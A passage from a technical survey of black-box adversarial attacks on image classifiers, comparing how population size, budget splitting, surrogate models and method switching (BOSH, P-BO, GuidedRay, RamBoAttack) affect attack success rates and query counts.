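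Refreshing a population can also produce candidates that are too similar. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) attacks a classifier through a patch on the image, using differential evolution, which makes new candidates by combining existing ones. The initial candidates differ too little, so the new ones are nearly alike and waste queries. To counter this, the attack uses a mutation rate that forces larger changes. BOSH runs the same risk when a few search paths supply most of the good directions in its density model.

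In *MoCo-EA* (2026), the number of candidates matters much less than how the attack generates them. The paper compares its evolutionary attack with a traditional one on CIFAR-10, using populations of 15, 30 and 45. Under the ℓ2 norm, the traditional attack's success rate rose from 3.3% with a population of 15 to 10.0% with 45. MoCo-EA succeeded every time at all three sizes, so enlarging its population only increased the number of queries.

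Larger populations can also look more efficient than they are. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the traditional attack needed an average of 488 generations with a population of 15 and 316 with a population of 45. If it evaluates every member once per generation, that is about 7,300 and 14,200 candidates, respectively. Under the ℓ1 norm, the larger population needed fewer candidates, about 370 compared with 1,450. A comparison that counts generations or fixes the pool size can therefore miss that a larger population needs more evaluations in some cases and fewer in others.

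Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, gave every method they compared the same population of 500 and limit of 500 generations. Their attacks are score-based, so even failed candidates provide information for the search. At a tight limit of 0.01 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, with no penalty on the length of the perturbation, differential evolution and a genetic algorithm each succeeded in 2.6% of attacks and two other methods in 1.3%. All of these successes appeared at the first count, so the random starting population contained them and hundreds of generations of new candidates added none. New candidates can't help if the size limit excludes nearly every adversarial perturbation. At limits of 0.1 and 0.2, most methods changed the prediction for a majority of images.

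Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that attacks have many local optima, which would be a reason to expect resampling to help. Runs of their local search with different random seeds ended at different perturbations, but this doesn't show how many local optima there are. The search raises randomly chosen pixels until the prediction changes, then lowers each of those pixels as far as it can while keeping the prediction wrong. It would also end at different perturbations on a flat boundary, which has only one shortest perturbation. With a flat boundary, the prediction changes once a weighted sum of the pixel changes reaches a threshold. Once the sum is exactly at the threshold, lowering any single pixel that contributes to it restores the correct prediction, so the search stops even if a shorter perturbation exists. The different end points do show that changing one pixel at a time is a weak way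 to refine a perturbation.

### Escaping along a single path

Recent hard-label research has mostly tried to improve one search path instead of refreshing a pool of candidate directions. Ma and colleagues add gradients from surrogate models to ray search, and Xu and colleagues add momentum. Both methods make each step more accurate but don't add new directions from elsewhere during the search.

*TtBA*, a hard-label attack from 2025, deals with local optima directly. It estimates the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary, at the current boundary point. It then forms a new direction by adding k times the unit normal to the current unit direction. As k grows from zero, the boundary distance falls and then rises, and a binary search finds k_bridge, the value of k at which the distance returns to its initial value. The distance is smallest somewhere between zero and k_bridge. The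 paper finds that two thirds of k_bridge is close to the best choice, rather than the half that a symmetric curve would give.

According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, TtBA also uses the curvature of the boundary to detect when it is stuck in a local optimum. BOSH resamples after every cut, whether or not the surviving directions are stuck. Resampling only the stuck directions would save queries when a direction is still improving. It would also make the inheritance problem easier to handle, because a direction that has stopped improving gives a clear baseline for the directions sampled from it.

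## When combining search methods lowers attack success

Adding a second search method to an attack can lower the attack's success rate. In one score-based attack, using the losses of a second model cut the success rate on a transformer from 77.5% to 43.9%.

An attacker can combine search methods in three ways. Nesting runs one method inside another. For example, BOSH runs Sign-OPT inside a halving schedule. Switching runs one method and then continues from its result with another. For example, GuidedRay screens directions and then refines one by flipping blocks. An ensemble runs several complete attacks on the same input and keeps the smallest perturbation.

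### The guarantee for ensembles

An ensemble counts as breaking an image if any member breaks it. If every member keeps its full query budget and runs exactly as it would alone, the ensemble breaks every image that its best member breaks, so its success rate is at least as high as that member's.

Nested and switched methods can do worse than their best part, and so can an ensemble whose members share one budget. The likely causes are that the parts split a fixed budget, a schedule discards searches that would have succeeded, one part gives another misleading information, or the parts are poorly matched.

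AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the usual example of an ensemble. It runs four attacks, three white-box and one score-based, and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds, so removing an attack can never raise the success rate. An ablation can therefore measure how much each attack adds, but it can't identify one that hurts the ensemble, and its results are mostly about white-box search.

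Hard-label attacks can also complement each other. In Duwe and colleagues' tests, DACES found smaller perturbations than CGBA on ResNet-50, but CGBA did better on VGG-16 and ViT. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image would give a median no larger than the better attack's on all three networks, but would take twice as many queries.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose attack A succeeds on 50% of images with 1,000 queries and on 30% with 500, while attack B succeeds on 20% with 500. If their successes are independent, giving each attack 500 queries breaks

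1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.20) = 44%

of the images, which is six points worse than giving all 1,000 queries to A. If A already reaches 45% with 500 queries, the same split breaks 56%, a gain of six points. The break-even point is 37.5%.

The result also depends on how far the two attacks succeed on the same images:

| A's success with 500 queries | B breaks only images that A breaks | Independent | No image in common |
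|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| 45% | 45% | 56% | 65% |

In the first row, splitting the budget can never beat 50%. In general, splitting helps only if B breaks more new images than A loses by giving up half its queries. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because an image close to the decision boundary tends to be easy for every attack.

In the Sign-OPT paper's MNIST experiments, Sign-OPT succeeded on 46% of images with 4,000 queries and on 84% with 8,000, while Guessing Smart succeeded on 41% with 4,000. If the two attacks' successes were independent, splitting 8,000 queries equally between them would succeed on about 68% of images, 16 points less than using all 8,000 on Sign-OPT.

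An unequal split can avoid most of this loss. On ImageNet, Guessing Smart did no better with 160,000 queries than with 4,000. An attacker with 160,000 queries could therefore try Guessing Smart for the first 4,000 and use the remaining 97.5% for Sign-OPT.

A transfer attack can use even fewer queries. In a score-based test against Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues chose every query using a surrogate model, without using the target model's earlier outputs. The attack succeeded on only 39.8% of the images, but at least half of those successes took no more than two queries. Trying two such queries first would break about a fifth of the images and leave 998 of the 1,000 queries for another method.

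The attack in *GuidedRay* picks one of four image alterations at random for each candidate direction, so each alteration gets about a quarter of the tests. Colour changes were the best of the four on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The mixture beat colour changes alone on ImageNet but not on the two CIFAR datasets, where some of its tests went to weaker alterations. *GuidedRay* keeps the mixture because it removes the need to choose an alteration for each dataset.

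### Discarding searches too early

Successive halving is the obvious place to look for losses from early discarding, since it stops most searches before they converge. On 100 MNIST images, Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT with halving from 30 starts and no resampling. It succeeded on 55% of the images with 161,183 queries each. Whether that is a loss depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Success | Queries per image | Halving compared with the baseline |
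|---|---|---|---|
| One start | 49% | 25,456 | 6 more images, 6.3 times the queries |
| 30 full restarts | 57% | 771,283 | 2 fewer images, 21% of the queries |
| BOSH, 30 starts | 67% | 252,014 | 12 fewer images, 64% of the queries |

The comparison with 30 full restarts comes closest to isolating the effect of discarding directions, because both methods begin with the same number of them. Discarding makes the attack succeed on two fewer images and raises the average perturbation only from 0.98 to 0.99. The paper's two figures for a single start, 49% and 51%, also differ by two images, so the drop in successes could easily be chance.

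Halving used about as many queries as six full restarts, so an attacker with a fixed query budget would compare those two options. Six restarts should succeed on between 49% of the images, the rate for one restart, and 57%, the rate for 30. Halving's 55% could therefore be a gain of up to six images or a loss of up to two. If success grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of restarts, six would reach about 53%, slightly less than halving.

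The gap between halving and BOSH reflects what resampling added, not what discarding cost.

Xiao and colleagues give no success rates for different cutting intervals, so the two-image loss applies only to the interval they used. A much shorter interval could cause a larger loss. Early discarding is therefore a plausible cause of failure, but these results don't demonstrate it.

### When a second model misleads the search

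The clearest losses come from P-BO, the score-based attack that uses a surrogate's loss as the starting estimate in a Gaussian process. Cheng and colleagues tested it on ImageNet without the surrogate, with the surrogate's loss at full weight, and with a weight that the attack adjusts as it runs. The success rates within 1,000 queries were:

| Target model | No surrogate | Full weight | Adjusted weight |
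|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 89.2% | 60.8% | 91.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% | 78.7% | 98.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.5% | 43.9% | 83.6% |

All three versions have the same budget and discard nothing, so the surrogate must cause the drop in attack success. The Gaussian process corrects the surrogate's loss using the points already queried, but the correction fades with distance from them. In a high-dimensional space, most candidates are far from every earlier query, so the attack keeps relying on the surrogate even after earlier queries have shown it to be wrong elsewhere.

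The full-weight version often needed fewer queries when it succeeded. On MobileNet-v2, its median was 26 queries, compared with 85 without the surrogate. Part of this difference arises because the median covers only successful attacks, and the full-weight version failed on many of the images that had needed more queries without the surrogate. The median query count alone could therefore make a component that lowers the success rate look useful.

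A short calculation shows when the surrogate should help. P-BO's regret bound is proportional to the norm of f − λf′, where f is the target's loss, f′ the surrogate's loss and λ its weight. Suppose both losses have norm 1, and let c be the cosine similarity between them. Then

‖f − λf′‖² = 1 − 2λc + λ².

This is smallest at λ = c, where it equals 1 − c², so the best weight never makes the bound worse. At full weight it equals 2 − 2c, which is below 1 only if c is greater than one half. The norms that enter the bound are:

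| Similarity c | No surrogate | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

P-BO can't calculate c, because it knows the target's loss only at the points it has queried. It estimates the weight from these points. If y holds the target's losses there, y′ holds the surrogate's and K is the matrix of kernel values, it looks for the λ that minimises

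(y − λy′)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′).

For a fixed kernel, the best weight is λ = y′ᵀK⁻¹y / y′ᵀK⁻¹y′. For example, let K be the identity matrix, the target's losses be y = (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the surrogate's be y′ = (0.2, 0.8, −1). The expression is 1.50 without the surrogate and 2.58 at full weight, so giving the surrogate full weight is worse than ignoring it. The best weight, 0.18, lowers the expression only slightly, to 1.45.

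By the fifth iteration, the estimated weight was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. P-BO rescales both sets of losses to similar ranges, so these weights should roughly reflect how similar the models are, and they fit the results well. On CIFAR-10, a similarity of 0.8 would make full weight nearly ideal, and the full-weight attack with the main surrogate succeeded on at least 99.7% of images while using at most about a quarter of the queries. On ImageNet, a similarity of 0.4 would make full weight worse than no surrogate.

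The loss occurs with different surrogates. Cheng and colleagues also ran the attack in a smaller search space with four surrogates and three targets. Full weight lowered the success rate in all twelve combinations, by 8 to 28 percentage points, while the adjusted weight raised it in all twelve, by at most 3.7 points. An attacker who uses a surrogate at full weight on ImageNet therefore risks a large drop in success, while one who adjusts the weight can expect a small gain and usually needs fewer queries.

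Whether a surrogate helps also depends on how the attack uses it. In the same paper, the RGF attack estimates the target's gradient from random directions, and P-RGF adds a surrogate's gradient. Against mPLUG-Owl, an image-captioning model, RGF succeeded on 56 of 120 images (46.7%) and P-RGF on only 41 (34.2%). The same surrogate raised P-BO's success on this model from 79.2% to 83.3%, even at full weight. P-RGF did better than RGF on the two other captioning models. The drop on mPLUG-Owl fits Cheng and colleagues' argument that a surrogate's gradient can mislead because it describes only the area around the current point, but 120 images is a small sample.

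### When the parts don't suit each other

A starting point that is good on its own can be bad for a particular search. The best evidence is DPAttack's frequency-based start. On the adversarially trained network, it did much worse than the all-ones start when the search flipped equal-sized blocks, but slightly better when the search flipped whole runs of the same sign. The loss must therefore come from combining the frequency-based start with equal-sized blocks.

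Showing this kind of mismatch takes four results, with each start paired with each search. *GuidedRay* provides three of them for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries:

| Starting direction | Systematic block flips | Random block flips |
|---|---|---|
| All ones | 38.9% | not tested |
| From GuidedRay's screening | 81.0% | 69.5% |

Replacing GuidedRay's optimiser with random block flips lowered attack success by 11.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.2 points on CIFAR-100, from 30.4% to 23.2%. But random flips may be a weaker search from any start. If they also lowered success by 11.5 points from the all-ones start on CIFAR-10, the drop would not be evidence that they combine poorly with GuidedRay's screening. Without a result for random flips from the all-ones start, the experiment shows only that both the screening and the optimiser matter.

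The replacement looks weak. It picks a random starting position and block length, and cuts the block off at the end of the vector. On average, a block covers a third of all pixel values, and only about 6% of blocks cover less than 1/32 of them. Flipping so many signs at once rarely helps when most of them are already right. The systematic search keeps moving to smaller blocks, and with 3,000 queries it matched the success rate that random flips reached with 5,000.

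BOSH allows a fuller comparison, since Xiao and colleagues wrapped it around three base attacks. The success rates were:

| Base attack | MNIST, alone | MNIST, in BOSH | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, in BOSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 41% | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| OPT | 46% | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| Sign-OPT | 51% | 67% | 51% | 65% |

BOSH improved all three attacks on both datasets but used roughly ten times as many queries. On MNIST, BOSH's success rate is 14 points lower with the Boundary attack than with Sign-OPT. The Boundary attack is ten points behind Sign-OPT even without BOSH, so only the other four points could come from the Boundary attack combining poorly with BOSH. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation leaves seven points. The tests used only 100 images per dataset, so neither figure is firm evidence that the Boundary attack works poorly with BOSH.

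Choosing a bad base attack still wastes many queries. BOSH used 1.67 million queries per MNIST image with the Boundary attack, more than six times as many as with Sign-OPT, and succeeded on fewer images.

### A small loss that may only be a cost

GuidedRay's untargeted attack looks at first like another case of mismatch. It has no target class to guide it, so it adds random noise to the original image, takes the signs of the noise as a direction, and tests up to 50 such directions. If none passes, it falls back on the all-ones start. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the success rates were:

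| Queries | RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.9% | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 3,000 | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| 5,000 | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The deficits could come from using part of the query budget on screening tests. Between 500 and 1,000 queries, RayS gained about 0.04 points per query, so wasting 30 queries would produce the 1.2-point deficit at 500. At 3,000 queries, wasting about 40 would produce the 0.4-point deficit. Both numbers are within the limit of 50 tests. If this explanation is right, the deficit should shrink as the budget grows.

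The noise directions might also work poorly with block flipping. In the experiment with frequency-based starts, flipping equal blocks on ViT had a success rate 23 percentage points lower from Gaussian noise than from the all-ones direction. With a gap that large, GuidedRay would probably have done much worse if most of its ImageNet attacks had started from noise.

Chance is a third possible explanation, since the deficits are only twelve and four images out of 1,000. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same screening raised success by 6.2 and 8.3 points at 500 queries, but by only 2.5 and 1.5 points at 5,000. The ImageNet result is better evidence that screening adds little on that dataset than that it lowers success.

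### Switching when progress stops

Switching avoids most of the cost of a split budget if the attacker waits until one method has stopped improving. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, use this rule for hard-label attacks with ℓ2 perturbations. Their attack has three stages:

1. Run HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT until the perturbation stops shrinking by more than a set amount over a few hundred or a few thousand queries.
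2. Change small blocks of pixels, chosen at random, until this also stops helping.
3. Refine the result with Sign-OPT.

The second stage, BlockDescent, moves the pixels in each chosen block towards their values in the original image. It queries the model only if the new image is closer to the original than the current one, and keeps the change if the image still has the wanted class. After trying every position, it reduces the step size and starts again.

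Each stage starts from the previous stage's result, so switching doesn't lose progress. On CIFAR-10, the rule checks Sign-OPT's progress about every 400 queries, less than 1% of the 50,000-query budget. The attacker loses more than that only if the first method would have started improving again.

Vo and colleagues tested the attack on 900 targeted pairs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. With 50,000 queries, the results were:

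| Measure | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | RamBoAttack from HopSkipJump | RamBoAttack from Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, success | 82.0% | 73.3% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, success | 55.3% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10, mean size | 0.460 | 0.420 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| CIFAR-10, median size | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.260 | 0.261 |

Every attack had the same number of queries, so a larger budget doesn't explain these gains. The comparison between Sign-OPT and the version that starts from it best isolates the effect of BlockDescent, the only new component. Adding BlockDescent raised success on ImageNet by 19 points. On CIFAR-10, it cut the mean perturbation by 27% but the median by only 2%, so most of the improvement came from a minority of pairs on which Sign-OPT had done badly.

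Vo and colleagues call a pair of images a hard case if an attack still needs a large perturbation after 50,000 queries. At perturbation thresholds between 0.9 and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump. Testing a new attack only on pairs where other attacks failed would favour the new one, because some of those failures were due to chance. So they also collected 115 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack, and RamBoAttack still did better on these than the other attacks.

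Switching methods had little effect where the first method rarely got stuck. RamBoAttack performed about as well as Sign-OPT on easy CIFAR-10 pairs and in untargeted attacks on both datasets, which is consistent with the small overhead of checking for progress.

Escaping from a local minimum is only part of the explanation. BlockDescent accepts only images closer to the original, so it can't take a path along which the distance first rises. In the toy classifier with the added wall, a search that has stopped straight to the right of the original, at 0.43, would stay there because any step back towards the original restores the correct class. BlockDescent can help when noise in the gradient estimates has stopped the search, or when changing a few pixels can shorten the perturbation but changing all of them at once can't.

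Vo and colleagues don't report results for BlockDescent alone with the full query budget, or for restarting Sign-OPT when BlockDescent would take over. Their results show that the combination works, but not that it works better than a simpler use of the remaining queries.

An attacker can also use a search to choose the combination of attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao et al., 2021) searches over sequences of attacks and their settings for each defended model. On ten models, this found between 3% and 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Such a search can return a single attack if no combination does better on its sample of images, so it should keep a harmful component only if the sample is unrepresentative. However, testing the sequences also takes queries, which an attacker with hard-label access would have to count.
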